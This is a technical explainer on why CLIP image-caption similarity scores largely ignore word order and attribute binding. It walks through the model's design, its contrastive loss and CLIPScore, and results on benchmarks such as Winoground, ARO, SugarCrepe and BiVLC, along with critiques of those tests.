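# Why CLIP image-text scores behave like a bag of words and miss wrong details in captions

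## How does CLIP turn a picture and a caption into one score?

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, is a model that OpenAI released in 2021. It takes one picture and one caption and returns one number that measures how well they match. The number should be high for a photograph of a beach with the caption "a beach in summer" and low for the same photograph with "a bowl of soup". Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million pictures from the internet, each with its accompanying text.

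CLIP scores depend much more on which objects and words a caption contains than on how the caption combines them, so "the grass is eating the horse" may score about as well as "the horse is eating the grass". *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave Like Bags-of-Words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) compares this behaviour to a bag of words, which in text processing is a text reduced to the words it contains, without their order. The scores also often fail to drop when a caption gets a single colour, number, time or brand wrong. Whether the two faults have the same cause depends on how CLIP computes the score.

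### From picture and caption to two vectors

CLIP is a dual encoder, a model made of two neural networks that work separately. An image encoder turns the picture into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and a text encoder does the same for the caption. The model combines the two vectors only in the last step, to produce the score. *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (Lo, 2026) describes this step as a single inner product. Keeping the encoders separate makes the model efficient, because a picture library can compute its image vectors once, store them, and compare every later query with all of them by simple multiplication. But it also means that no step compares the word "red" with the part of the picture where the red thing is.

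CLIP's image encoder comes in several versions. One that appears often in the literature is ViT-B/32, which *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) describes. It takes a picture of 224 by 224 pixels and cuts it into a 7 by 7 grid of square patches. It turns each patch into a vector and adds one extra vector, the class token, that corresponds to no patch. Twelve transformer layers then update every vector with a weighted mixture of all the others, so the final class token can carry information from the whole picture. CLIP keeps the class token and drops the 49 patch vectors, a step called pooling. A learned matrix, the projection, then maps the pooled vector to 512 numbers. Radford and colleagues also trained versions on an older kind of network, the ResNet, which pool differently but also produce one vector.

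The text encoder lowercases the caption and splits it into whole words or fragments from a vocabulary of 49,152. It accepts at most 76 of these pieces and adds a start marker and an end marker around them. A transformer then processes the sequence. Unlike in the image encoder, each piece can draw only on itself and the pieces before it. The end marker is the only position after the whole caption, so CLIP uses the vector there to represent the caption and discards the others. *The CLIP Model is Secretly an Image-to-Prompt Converter* (2023) describes how a separate projection matrix then maps the caption vector into the same space as the image vector.

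This design lets CLIP take word order into account. Reordering a caption changes which pieces each position can draw on, so the final vector will generally change too. The pseudocode in Radford and colleagues' paper also allows a simpler text encoder, a continuous bag of words, which combines the word vectors without regard to order and gives every arrangement of a caption the same result. The released models use the transformer instead. If CLIP behaves like a bag of words, that comes from its training rather than from how its text encoder works.

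The last preparation is to divide each vector by its own length, so that both have length one. Write *x* for the picture's vector after this step and *y* for the caption's. The similarity score is

$$\cos(x, y) = x \cdot y = \sum_{k=1}^{512} x_k\, y_k ,$$

the cosine of the angle between them. It could in principle lie anywhere from −1 to 1. In practice Hessel and colleagues never saw a negative value with ViT-B/32, and most values fell between roughly zero and 0.4. A score of 0.3 is thus a good match, although it looks like a poor one.

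### The contrastive loss

Training has to make the cosine large for true pairs and small for wrong ones. Radford and colleagues first tried to have the model predict the words of each caption, and found that this learned to recognise objects slowly. They switched to an easier task: given a batch of pictures and captions, find out which caption belongs to which picture. With *N* pairs in the batch there are *N* × *N* possible pairings, of which *N* are right and *N*² − *N* are wrong. The quantity that training drives down is the contrastive loss, also known as InfoNCE:

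$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\,t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\,t\,x_i\cdot y_j}} + \log\frac{e^{\,t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\,t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right]$$

Here *xᵢ* is the vector of picture *i*, *yᵢ* is the vector of its own caption, and *yⱼ* ranges over the vectors of all *N* captions in the batch. The model learns the positive scale *t* during training, and 1/*t* is the temperature. The first fraction compares picture *i* with all *N* captions and gives its own caption's share of the total. The second compares caption *i* with all *N* pictures and gives its own picture's share. A share of one adds nothing to the loss because its logarithm is zero, while a share near zero adds a lot.

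CLIP's scores fall within a narrow band, but the scale *t* turns small differences between them into large differences in odds. Radford and colleagues capped *t* at 100, and *InfCLIP* (Ki and Chung, 2026) gives the corresponding temperature of 0.01 for the trained CLIP model it uses. At that setting, a gap of 0.01 between two cosines multiplies the odds by *e*, or about 2.7, and a gap of 0.10 multiplies them by about 22,000. Each training batch had 32,768 pairs. If a true caption scores 0.30 and the other 32,767 captions each score 0.20, the true caption gets about 40% of the probability. If the others score 0.15, it gets 99%, and further training on that picture can reduce the loss only slightly. The other captions were written for other pictures and hardly ever include a rearranged copy of the true one, which affects what the loss rewards.

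SigLIP, a later family of dual encoders from Google DeepMind, replaces this competition with a separate yes-or-no decision for every picture-caption pair in the batch (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023, *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*). It still turns the picture and the caption into one vector each and compares them once, as does the newer generation in *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025).

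### CLIPScore and the uses of the score

Hessel and colleagues turned the cosine into a measure of caption quality. They put the words "A photo depicts" in front of the caption, compute both vectors with ViT-B/32, and calculate

$$\text{CLIPScore} = 2.5 \times \max(\cos(x, y),\, 0).$$

Negative cosines become zero, and multiplying by 2.5 maps the usual range of 0 to 0.4 onto 0 to 1. A cosine of 0.30 becomes 0.75. The result can exceed 1. Hessel and colleagues warn that the factor suits only ViT-B/32. The rescaling doesn't change how captions rank, except that negative cosines, which are rare, all tie at zero.

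Papers use the name "CLIPScore" for different formulas. *LogicVal* (2026), a benchmark for image generators, uses it for the raw cosine, which ranges from −1 to 1, while *Fine-tuning Flow Matching Generative Models with Intermediate Feedback* (2025) defines "CLIP Score" as 100 times the cosine. A cosine of 0.30 may therefore be reported as 0.30, as 30, or as 0.75 under the original formula, which multiplies it by 2.5.

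The oldest use of the score is retrieval, which means finding the pictures that fit a query or the captions that fit a picture, and caption evaluation came next. Earlier metrics usually compared a machine's caption with several captions that people had written for the same picture. CLIPScore, by Hessel and colleagues, needs no human-written captions for comparison, yet it agreed better with human ratings. On Flickr8K-Expert, a standard set of expert judgements, its rank correlation was 51.2 (100 is perfect agreement), against 44.9 for SPICE, a strong older metric. It could process about 4,000 pairs a minute on a single consumer graphics card. Metrics built on large language models now often agree better with people, according to *BEiTScore* (2026), but they take much longer to run.

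The score has probably been applied to more pictures in filtering training data than in any other use. *LAION-5B* (2022) describes a public collection of web pictures with their texts, which excluded English pairs with a cosine below 0.28 and all other pairs below 0.26. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) puts the pool before this step at 50 billion pairs and compares the cut-offs of different projects. DataComp, a later collection, kept the top 30% of its pool, which meant a cosine of at least 0.281 with ViT-B/32 but only 0.243 with the larger ViT-L/14, so a cosine means little unless one knows which model produced it. Ki and Chung write that most methods for selecting such data still rely mainly on this score, but they found it a poor guide among the highest-scoring pairs. When they sorted a dataset by score and trained a new model on each tenth separately, the highest-scoring tenth did not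 give the best model.

People also use the score to judge generated images, by comparing each image with the prompt that produced it. *LogicVal* describes it as one of three widely used measures for this. The paper's prompts are too long for standard CLIP, so the paper uses a variant that accepts longer text.

### Three ways for a caption to be wrong

An example photograph shows a red car on a gravel drive, with a blue dog next to it and a lawn behind. The true caption is "a red car and a blue dog".

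A swap error keeps all the words in a caption but rearranges them, as when "a red car and a blue dog" becomes "a blue car and a red dog". The two captions contain what Lo calls the same multiset of words, meaning the same words the same number of times. The error is in the binding, which is the assignment of attributes to objects or of objects to roles. The example with the horse and the grass swaps roles.

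A substitution error replaces a correct word in a caption with one that does not fit the picture. For example, *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a test of caption matching, replaces "sitting" with "standing" in "a man sitting in front of a laptop computer".

An addition error adds a false detail to a caption without removing anything. "A red car and a blue dog on a street" is right about the car and the dog but wrong about the street. Kargi, Uselis and Oh (2026) call such captions half-truths in *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval*. They start from a short correct description, the anchor, and append exactly one detail that is plausible in context but false of the picture. A sensible score should be lower for the longer caption, because only that caption contains an error.

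### A toy scorer that only adds up words

A deliberately simple scorer shows what bag-of-words behaviour would mean for each of these errors. Suppose that the vector of a caption is just the sum of one vector per word. The inner product with the picture's vector *v* then splits into one term per word:

$$v\cdot(u_{\text{red}}+u_{\text{car}}+u_{\text{blue}}+u_{\text{dog}}) = v\cdot u_{\text{red}}+v\cdot u_{\text{car}}+v\cdot u_{\text{blue}}+v\cdot u_{\text{dog}}$$

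Each term measures how strongly the picture supports one word, regardless of the other words. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the photograph's support is 0.11 for "car", 0.09 for "dog", 0.06 for "red" and 0.04 for "blue". "Green" gets 0.05 because of the lawn. "Street" gets 0.04 because cars are usually on streets and a gravel drive looks a little like one. "Cat" gets 0.03, and small words such as "a" and "on" get 0.

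| Caption | Kind | Sum of supports (invented) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| a red car and a blue dog | true | 0.06 + 0.11 + 0.04 + 0.09 | 0.30 |
| a blue car and a red dog | swap | 0.04 + 0.11 + 0.06 + 0.09 | 0.30 |
| a green car and a blue dog | substitution | 0.05 + 0.11 + 0.04 + 0.09 | 0.29 |
| a red car and a blue cat | substitution | 0.06 + 0.11 + 0.04 + 0.03 | 0.24 |
| a red car and a blue dog on a street | addition | 0.06 + 0.11 + 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.04 | 0.34 |

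The swap leaves the score unchanged, whatever the supports are, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Replacing "red" with "green" changes the total by the difference between two small terms, 0.06 and 0.05, and that difference shrinks further when the false colour appears elsewhere in the picture. Replacing the dog with a cat lowers the score by 0.06, so the scorer can penalise a false word heavily when the picture gives that word little support. The half-truth scores highest because its false detail has some support and the scorer cannot subtract for a detail that is merely absent from the picture. With a cut-off of 0.28, a LAION-style filter would keep every caption in the table except the one with the cat.

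A cosine also divides by the length of the caption's vector, which grows as words are added. If every word vector has length one and is at right angles to the others, four words make a vector of length 2, and five make one of length √5, about 2.24. A fifth word therefore raises the cosine only if it increases the sum by more than 11.8%. "Street" increases the sum by 13.3%, from 0.30 to 0.34, so the score rises only from 0.30 to about 0.304. Under these assumptions, a false fifth word raises the score if its support exceeds a little under half the average support of the four true words, and the swap still leaves the score unchanged.

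Lo proves in general that if a caption's vector depends only on which words the caption contains, the true caption and its swap get identical scores for every picture, however good the image encoder is. CLIP's text encoder does not meet that condition exactly, so the two scores will usually differ, even if only slightly.

In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) measured how closely CLIP vectors match sums of concept vectors, using artificial scenes with two objects. They estimated a vector for each concept, such as a colour or a shape, by averaging the vectors of all the scenes that contain it, and then tried to rebuild each scene's vector by adding the concept vectors. The sums accounted for 83% of the variation among caption vectors but only 30% among picture vectors. When the estimates could also depend on an object's position in the scene, the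 figure rose to 71% for pictures but only to 84% for captions. A sum that depends on position is no longer a strict bag of words, because "red" may contribute differently when it belongs to the other object. Real CLIP therefore only approximates the additive scorer.

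## What shows that the score ignores word order and relations?

CLIP only approximates the additive scorer, so we have to measure how it treats rearranged captions. Since 2022, several groups have built tests to do this. Summaries of the results tend to conflate three claims.

The broadest claim is that the score ignores word order, staying the same however the words are arranged, even if "the horse is eating the grass" becomes "grass the eating horse the is". A model fails at attribute binding if the score does not drop when two objects in the caption swap colours. It fails at relations if the score does not drop when the two participants swap places, as in "the grass is eating the horse", or when "left" replaces the correct "right". Relations also require the model to know what "behind" looks like, as well as which object the caption puts behind the other.

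A model completely indifferent to word order would also fail to detect swapped attributes and swapped participants. But a model that misses these swaps may still be sensitive to order. It could give a garbled sentence a lower score and still score a caption the same after the car and the dog in it trade colours. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, define bag-of-words behaviour as a tendency to treat a picture or a text as an unordered set of concepts. This definition is mostly about binding, because an unordered set doesn't include which concept goes with which.

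### Winoground

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, April 2022) is the test that made the problem widely known. Four experts in vision and language research wrote its 400 items by hand and illustrated them with stock photographs. Each item has two pictures and two captions that use the same words in a different order. For example, one caption might describe a tree in a shopping cart and the other a shopping cart in a tree. The model scores all four combinations of caption and picture.

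Write $s_{ab}$ for the score of caption *a* with picture *b*, so that $s_{00}$ and $s_{11}$ belong to the right pairings and $s_{01}$ and $s_{10}$ to the wrong ones. The text score is the share of items in which the model prefers the right caption for both pictures, and the image score is the share in which it prefers the right picture for both captions:

$$\text{text: } s_{00}>s_{10}\ \text{ and }\ s_{11}>s_{01} \qquad\qquad \text{image: } s_{00}>s_{01}\ \text{ and }\ s_{11}>s_{10}$$

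The group score is the share of items that meet all four conditions.

If a model assigns the four scores at random, each of the two comparisons in the text score has a 1/2 chance of coming out right. The comparisons involve different numbers, so they are independent and the chance level is 1/2 × 1/2, or 25%. The image score has the same chance level. For the group score, both right pairings must score higher than both wrong ones, so $s_{00}$ and $s_{11}$ must be the two highest of the four numbers. Any of the six possible pairs is equally likely to be the highest two, so the chance level is 1/6, or 16.67%. This is higher than the product of the text and image chance levels, 1/16, because the two conditions share the same four numbers and so are not independent.

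A strict bag-of-words scorer gets zero on all three measures, which is worse than random. It gives both captions the same score for any one picture, so it never ranks the right caption higher. It also ranks the same picture first for both captions, so it is wrong about at least one.

| | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 89.50 | 88.50 | 85.50 |
| Random scores | 25.00 | 25.00 | 16.67 |
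| Strict bag of words | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 30.75 | 10.50 | 8.00 |

For the human scores, at least ten crowd workers judged whether each picture matched each caption, seeing one pair at a time. CLIP scores far below humans, and its image and group scores are also well below chance. We would expect this from a scorer that is nearly a bag of words, because it gives the two captions almost the same score. If one picture scores higher for reasons unrelated to word order, it scores higher for both captions. Similarly, most models had a group score of zero on items whose two pictures came from one photo series. Thrush and colleagues attribute this to a fixed preference for one picture or one caption. They also suggest that the image encoders may be too weak to separate such similar pictures, which would be a problem with vision rather than with handling word order.

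CLIP's text score is right on 123 of 400 items, which looks slightly better than the 100 or so expected by chance. But more than half of this advantage comes from 26 items in which the rearrangement changes both objects and relations, often by changing the part of speech, as in "presenting the watch" and "watching the present". These captions share word stems rather than whole words, so a bag-of-words model could distinguish them. CLIP got 21 of the 26 right. On the other 374 items it got 102 right, or 27%, which is within the range expected by chance.

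Winoground also tested eleven other architectures, several of which let words and image regions interact before scoring, and they did little better than CLIP. None reached chance on the group score, and the best, VinVL, got 14.5%. The models of 2022 therefore shared this weakness, which was not limited to dual encoders.

### The ARO benchmark

Winoground has only 400 items, too few to separate attributes from relations with much precision. Some items also need more than composition. For example, one caption describes a zebra as something that "starts with Z and ends with A". Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore built a much larger benchmark, ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order).

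Its relation and attribution tests use Visual Genome, a collection of more than 100,000 photographs with labelled objects, attributes and relations. They include only objects that take up at least a quarter of the picture's width and height. Each picture is cropped to two such objects, and the captions follow a fixed sentence pattern. The relation test has 23,937 cases covering 48 relations. In each case, the model scores a true caption, such as "the dog is behind the tree", and the same caption with the objects swapped. The test leaves out relations that stay true after the swap, such as "next to". The attribution test has 28,748 cases covering 117 pairs of attributes, and it swaps the attributes instead, as in "the crouched cat and the open door" against "the open cat and the crouched door". Random guessing would score 50% on both tests.

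In the word-order test, the model has to pick the original caption out of five, so chance is 20%. The captions come from COCO and Flickr30k, two collections of everyday photographs with human-written captions. One wrong version shuffles only the nouns and adjectives, another only the other words, a third the order of three-word groups, and the fourth the words within each group. Shuffling the nouns and adjectives turns "Remarkable scene with a blue ball behind a green chair" into "green ball with a remarkable chair behind a blue scene", which is grammatical. Shuffling the words within each group gives "scene with remarkable a ball blue a green behind chair", which is not.

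Besides CLIP, the test covered three other models of the time: BLIP, X-VLM and FLAVA.

| Accuracy (%) | Chance | CLIP | BLIP | X-VLM | FLAVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes | 50 | 62 | 88 | 87 | 73 |
| Spatial relations | 50 | 56 | 66 | 74 | 34 |
| Verbs | 50 | 61 | 56 | 73 | 20 |
| Word order, COCO | 20 | 46 | 32 | 36 | 4 |
| Word order, Flickr30k | 20 | 60 | 37 | 47 | 13 |

The attribution row is evidence about binding. A model that knew the answer in about a quarter of the cases and guessed in the rest would reach CLIP's 62% accuracy. To reach BLIP's 88%, it would have to know the answer in about three quarters of them. So photographs of this kind contain enough information to identify the correct caption, and CLIP's score uses little of it.

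The relation figures overstate CLIP's accuracy because they average over relations, giving each one equal weight. "To the left of" and "to the right of" account for 15,482 of the roughly 20,000 spatial cases, and CLIP scored 49% on both. Counting every spatial case equally gives an accuracy of about 50%, which is chance. The verbs have the same problem. "Using", with 19 cases and 84% accuracy, counts as much as "wearing", with 949 cases and 47% accuracy. On "wearing", CLIP preferred captions like "the shirt is wearing the man" slightly more often than not. The other models also did poorly on left and right, all scoring between 49% and 52%. BLIP and X-VLM handle attributes well but still cannot tell left from right, which is a good reason to treat failure on relations separately from failure of binding.

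In the last two rows, CLIP picked the original caption two to three times as often as chance would, and more often than any of the other models. Contrary to the usual summary, then, its score does depend on word order. Its preference for normal order is weak, though, since it still chose a scrambled version in more than half of the COCO cases. FLAVA's 4% is far below chance, so it must systematically prefer scrambled captions. BLIP, the best model on attributes, is close to chance on order. A model can evidently have either a preference for well-formed sentences or the ability to bind attributes without much of the other.

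The picture matters least in the word-order test, because most of the wrong captions are recognisably garbled without it. Hsieh and colleagues have made this objection to similar benchmarks, and it also applies to some of ARO's relation captions. But CLIP fails many cases that a reader could solve from the text alone, and a flaw that makes a test easier cannot explain a low score. In the ARO paper, CLIP still finds many of the right pictures when the experimenters shuffle the words of every caption. NegCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on rearranged captions, does much better on word order but stays at 50% on left and right.

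### Two coloured objects in an empty scene

In tests that use photographs, a model could beat chance by favouring familiar phrases, because some pairings of attribute and object, such as "open door", are more common than their swaps, such as "open cat". *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest* found that ARO's true attribute captions contain pairings known from COCO nearly twice as often as the swapped captions do. Computer-generated scenes with arbitrary colours remove most of this advantage.

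Clark and Jaini (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers*, rendered pictures of two solids, such as a yellow sphere and a gray cube, and had models choose between two captions for each, with 1,000 examples per task. On control tasks, which tested whether a model recognised what was in the picture, the largest public CLIP model scored 91% for shape ("a sphere" or "a cylinder") and 94% for colour. The binding tasks used only attributes present in the picture. CLIP had to choose, for example, between "a yellow sphere" and "a gray sphere", or between a full description of both objects and the same description with attributes swapped. It scored between 48% and 54% on all eighteen of these tasks, where chance is 50%. Clark and Jaini also turned Google's image generator Imagen into a classifier by measuring how well it removed noise from a picture given each caption.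 Imagen scored 100% on full descriptions of shape and colour, so the pictures were clear enough. It did much worse on position, with 69% to 74% on full descriptions and roughly chance on most other position tasks.

*Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (Lewis, Yu and colleagues, 2022) shows that CLIP can recognise colours and shapes but often fails to match them correctly. When a scene contained one object, CLIP chose the right label, such as "red cube", from five options 92% to 98% of the time. When a scene contained two objects, such as a red cube and a yellow sphere, the options were the true label "red cube", the swapped labels "red sphere" and "yellow cube", and two random labels. CLIP's accuracy fell to 27% on one set of colour and shape combinations and 31% on another, against a chance level of 20%.

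An additive scorer would produce about this result. It can usually reject the random labels, because they tend to name something absent from the picture. "Red cube" then beats "red sphere" only if the picture supports "cube" more than "sphere", and beats "yellow cube" only if it supports "red" more than "yellow". If each comparison is a 50-50 guess, the true label scores highest one time in four. CLIP's errors also fit this account, since it got either the colour or the shape right in 98% of them. CLIP scored only 7% on a third set, which had just two combinations. That can still fit an additive scorer, because with so few combinations a steady preference for one colour or one shape would push nearly all the cases the same way.

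Pearson, Boulbarss and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models*, extended this test and varied the wrong answers while keeping the pictures the same. With three options and no swapped labels, CLIP scored 70% to 93% across four sets of pictures. With two swapped labels among five options, it scored 22% to 35%. Chance drops from 33% to 20%, which explains only a small part of the fall. A model can therefore appear to describe two-object scenes well when none of the wrong answers combine the right words incorrectly.

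These results are about the score, so they don't show whether the image and caption vectors each encode which attributes and roles belong to which objects, in a form that the cosine between them does not use.

### Which words move the score

*Scalable Performance Analysis for Vision-Language Models* (Castro, Ignat and Mihalcea, 2023) instead examines how much each word contributes. It uses SVO-Probes, a dataset with more than 48,000 pairs of pictures and sentences. Each caption has a matching picture and a wrong one that differs in the subject, verb or object. For a caption about a girl sitting on the grass, the wrong picture might show dogs sitting on the grass.

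CLIP's scores for right pictures overlap heavily with its scores for wrong ones. Words that fit both pictures raise both scores. When those words included a food, the score was 0.042 higher with the right picture and 0.050 higher with the wrong one. Castro and colleagues interpret this as bag-of-words behaviour. However, the overlap is weaker evidence than it seems, because it mixes scores from different captions, and some captions score high with almost any related picture. When the two pictures were compared for the same caption, CLIP scored the right one higher in 81% of cases where the verb differed, 87% where the subject differed and 89% where the object differed, against a chance level of 50%. A bag of words could also achieve this, since the wrong picture always lacks something the caption names, so the study doesn't test word order or binding. It does show that a high score alone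 is poor evidence that the caption is right, and that verbs affect the score somewhat less than nouns.

In *Grad-ECLIP*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the influence of words more directly. They used gradients, which show how much the score responds to small changes inside the network, to make a heat map of the importance of each part of the picture and each word of the caption. To check it, they deleted caption words in order of importance, and retrieval accuracy fell faster than when they followed the rankings of earlier methods.

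They then took 50 computer-generated scenes and compared the heat map for a phrase such as "red object" with the outline of the objects it describes. The average similarity (1 is a perfect match) was 0.67 for colours, 0.60 for shapes, 0.58 for materials, 0.46 for sizes and 0.28 for locations. Adding a location word to a shape, as in "left sphere", gave the same match as "sphere" alone. If "left" has no effect on the score, replacing it with "right" can't have one either, which would explain the 49% on ARO's left and right cases. Pearson and colleagues reached a related explanation by examining the vectors, which seem to represent left and right too similarly. For spatial relations, then, CLIP probably fails to capture what the words mean, even before it has to work out which object plays which role.

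Concrete words generally matter more. Among the 1,000 most frequent words in a set of COCO captions, people's ratings of a word's concreteness explained about a third of the variation in its importance. The word's frequency in a large text collection was not clearly related to its importance.

Zhao and colleagues also compared the heat map of a two-word phrase with the maps of its two words in 60 photographs. For phrases that fitted the picture, adding the word maps reproduced the phrase map almost exactly, with a similarity of about 0.98, while multiplying them gave only 0.72 to 0.79. Multiplication would be expected to fit best if "white horse" picked out only what is both white and a horse. But when a picture contained a horse that wasn't white, "white horse" produced nearly the same map and score as "horse". Taking the larger of the two word maps at each point did nearly as well as adding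 them (0.96 to 0.97), so the evidence against multiplication is stronger than the evidence for addition. The samples are small, and Zhao and colleagues caution that no heat map reflects a model's workings perfectly.

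## How much of the failure is an artefact of the tests?

A caption-matching test can make a model look better or worse than it is. If the wrong captions read badly, a model can reject them on the text alone and score well without using the picture. Blurry pictures or odd captions can also lower a model's score for reasons unrelated to how words combine. The tests of 2022 have both faults. Only unfairly hard tests can exaggerate CLIP's failure, but the easy ones matter too, because a good score on them proves little.

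### Answering without the picture

If a test's wrong captions are scrambled, a language model can pass without seeing the pictures by choosing the most probable caption, because it gives ordinary sentences higher probabilities than scrambled ones. *Whispers from the Neighbors* (2026) applies this method to ARO with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. GPT-2 scored 97.4% and 98.4% on ARO's two word-order tests, where CLIP scored 46% and 60% and chance is 20%. On the two Visual Genome tests, whose wrong captions are grammatical but often absurd, GPT-2 scored 59.6% and 79.0%, where chance is 50%. *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models* (2023) also concludes that choosing captions by text probability alone largely solves ARO.

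Hsieh and colleagues showed that the problem was common across benchmarks. They compared 17 versions of CLIP with two text-only models, one that rates how plausible a statement is (Vera) and one that checks grammar. One of the text-only models scored highest on nine of ten existing benchmark tasks. Most of these benchmarks used fixed rules to replace, swap or shuffle words, which produces captions like "Olives and grape inside a plate" that a model can recognise as wrong without seeing the image.

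SugarCrepe, which Hsieh and colleagues built in response, takes its pictures and true captions from COCO. ChatGPT wrote the false captions and was instructed to keep them fluent and sensible. For "Two adult bears play fight in the water", it wrote a version with a flock of ducks. The researchers then removed false captions that were also true of the picture, as can happen when "girl" replaces "child". Finally, they measured how much more plausible and how much more grammatical each true caption was than its false partner, and deleted items until each pair of differences was about as common as the same pair with both signs reversed. After this step, Vera and the grammar checker both scored about 50%, which is chance.

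An early remedy also looked less effective on the new test. Hsieh and colleagues trained CLIP further on COCO, with and without added wrong captions made by replacing a word according to a rule. On test captions made by the same rule, the added captions raised accuracy from 77% to 95%, the same as people. On SugarCrepe's replaced words, they raised it only from 85% to 88%. Much of the apparent gain must have come from learning to spot captions made by the rule.

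### The clues that remain in SugarCrepe

A model can still do well without the pictures on a test that was balanced against two text-only models. In *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025) audited 17 benchmarks, including SugarCrepe. They trained a model to write captions for pictures, trained it further on COCO captions, and then tested it without the pictures, taking the caption with the higher probability per word piece as its answer. It averaged 82.4% on SugarCrepe, against 72.9% for CLIP with the pictures.

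| SugarCrepe accuracy (%) | Items | People | CLIP (ViT-B/32) | Best of 17 CLIP models | Captioner without pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object replaced | 1,652 | 100 | 91 | 97 | 72 |
| Attribute replaced | 788 | 99 | 80 | 88 | 74 |
| Relation replaced | 1,406 | 97 | 69 | 75 | 82 |
| Object added | 2,062 | 99 | 77 | 93 | 98 |
| Attribute added | 692 | 99 | 69 | 86 | 99 |
| Objects swapped | 246 | 99 | 61 | 67 | 74 |
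| Attributes swapped | 666 | 100 | 64 | 75 | 78 |

Chance is 50% in every row. CLIP beats the captioner only when the false caption replaces an object or an attribute, so these rows are the best evidence that CLIP's score uses the picture. The addition rows are the least informative, since the captioner solves nearly all of their items. It does so partly because the false caption in these items is always longer, and longer texts tend to get lower probabilities. A text's probability is a product of one factor per word piece, each at most one. LLaMA-13B, a language model from Meta, got 92% of the added-object items right by picking the more probable caption. When the auditors corrected for length, its accuracy fell to 16%.

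On swaps, CLIP scores 11 to 14 points above chance, while the captioner scores 24 to 28 points above it. CLIP's small advantage could therefore come from a mild preference for normal-sounding captions, so these results can't show whether it binds anything. The text doesn't explain CLIP's poor scores either, because it favours the right caption.

Better filtering probably won't remove the clues in the captions. The grammar model that Hsieh and colleagues used as a filter scores 52.7% on the finished test, but two related models score 67.8% and 68.5%, and Flan-T5, a general language model, scores 79.5%. Udandarao and colleagues attribute the problem to people writing the true captions and a machine writing the false ones. They recommend taking both kinds of caption from one source, using several right or wrong captions per picture, and scoring two pictures and two captions together.

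SugarCrepe++ follows the second of these suggestions by adding another true caption that says the same thing in different words. A model passes an item only if it scores both true captions above the false one, which happens by chance one time in three. *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025) considers this version harder and more meaningful, because a model can no longer succeed by reacting to differences in wording. The choice of version can also change how models rank. In *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026), the paper's model scores below two older ones on parts of SugarCrepe but above both on SugarCrepe++. Both versions still use COCO pictures and captions, which many of the models have seen in training.

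### What else Winoground requires

Winoground scores two pictures and two captions together, so a model can't succeed by judging the captions alone. A text-only model prefers the same caption for both pictures, so it gets one picture wrong in every item and its text score is zero. However, many Winoground items are hard for reasons other than word order, so low scores can overstate how badly models handle it.

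Diwan, Berry and colleagues (2022), in *Why is Winoground Hard?*, labelled all 400 Winoground items by what they require. In 38 items the answer depends on something small, blurred or in the background, and CLIP's image and group scores on these are zero. Another 56 have unusual pictures and 50 have unusual captions, such as "the water rests below the sail" for a picture of a boat. Some need outside knowledge. One can be solved only by reading the French words for hot and cold in the pictures, and another only by knowing that lizards are cold-blooded and polar bears are not. In other items, a caption is arguably true of both pictures.

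Other items are too easy because rearranging the words changes what one of them means rather than the roles in the scene, as with "banana split". This is the only group of items on which CLIP beats chance on all three measures.

Diwan and colleagues then had CLIP rank all 800 pictures for each caption. The right picture was in the top two for 54% of captions and in the top ten for 81%. It would nearly always be in the top two if CLIP's only weakness were confusing the two pictures in an item. So for many items, CLIP has trouble with the picture or the caption apart from any confusion over word order.

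That leaves 171 items without any of these complications, and CLIP still does badly on them. The shared wording of the captions doesn't seem to be the main obstacle either. When the researchers averaged in the scores of reworded versions of each caption, such as "a person who looks at a cat on a screen", CLIP's group score rose only from 9.5% to 9.75%. Winoground's overall figure therefore exaggerates CLIP's weakness with word order, but removing the doubtful items doesn't eliminate it. *Where Compositionality Hides* (2026) reports a much higher group score on the full set, 30%, for LLaVA-1.5, a language model that receives picture features from one of CLIP's image encoders.

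### Testing in both directions

*BiVLC* (Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues, 2024) extends the two-picture design to SugarCrepe, which has the larger and cleaner set of captions. An image generator made four pictures for every false caption, and people chose the best one. Other annotators removed items in which the generated picture also fitted the original caption. These two steps discarded 61% of the material and left 2,933 items, each with a photograph, a generated picture and a caption for each picture. *BiVLC* uses Winoground's text, image and group scores.

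| BiVLC (%) | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, all items | 90.4 | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| Chance | 25.0 | 25.0 | 16.7 |
| CLIP, all items | 75.8 | 52.4 | 49.1 |
| CLIP, replacements | 82.1 | 60.4 | 57.3 |
| CLIP, additions | 70.3 | 44.6 | 39.6 |
| CLIP, swaps | 46.5 | 16.2 | 13.7 |

Results for Open CapPa, a captioning model that scores a caption by how probable it is given the picture, show how much a test's design matters. The model gets 90.6% on SugarCrepe, well ahead of every dual encoder of CLIP's size in the original comparison. Its group score on BiVLC is 42.0%, the lowest of all the models in that comparison, and its text score on the additions is 14.7%, below chance. Miranda and colleagues attribute this to a language bias, a preference for certain captions whatever the picture shows, which helps on SugarCrepe but hurts when the preferred caption is right for only one of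 two pictures.

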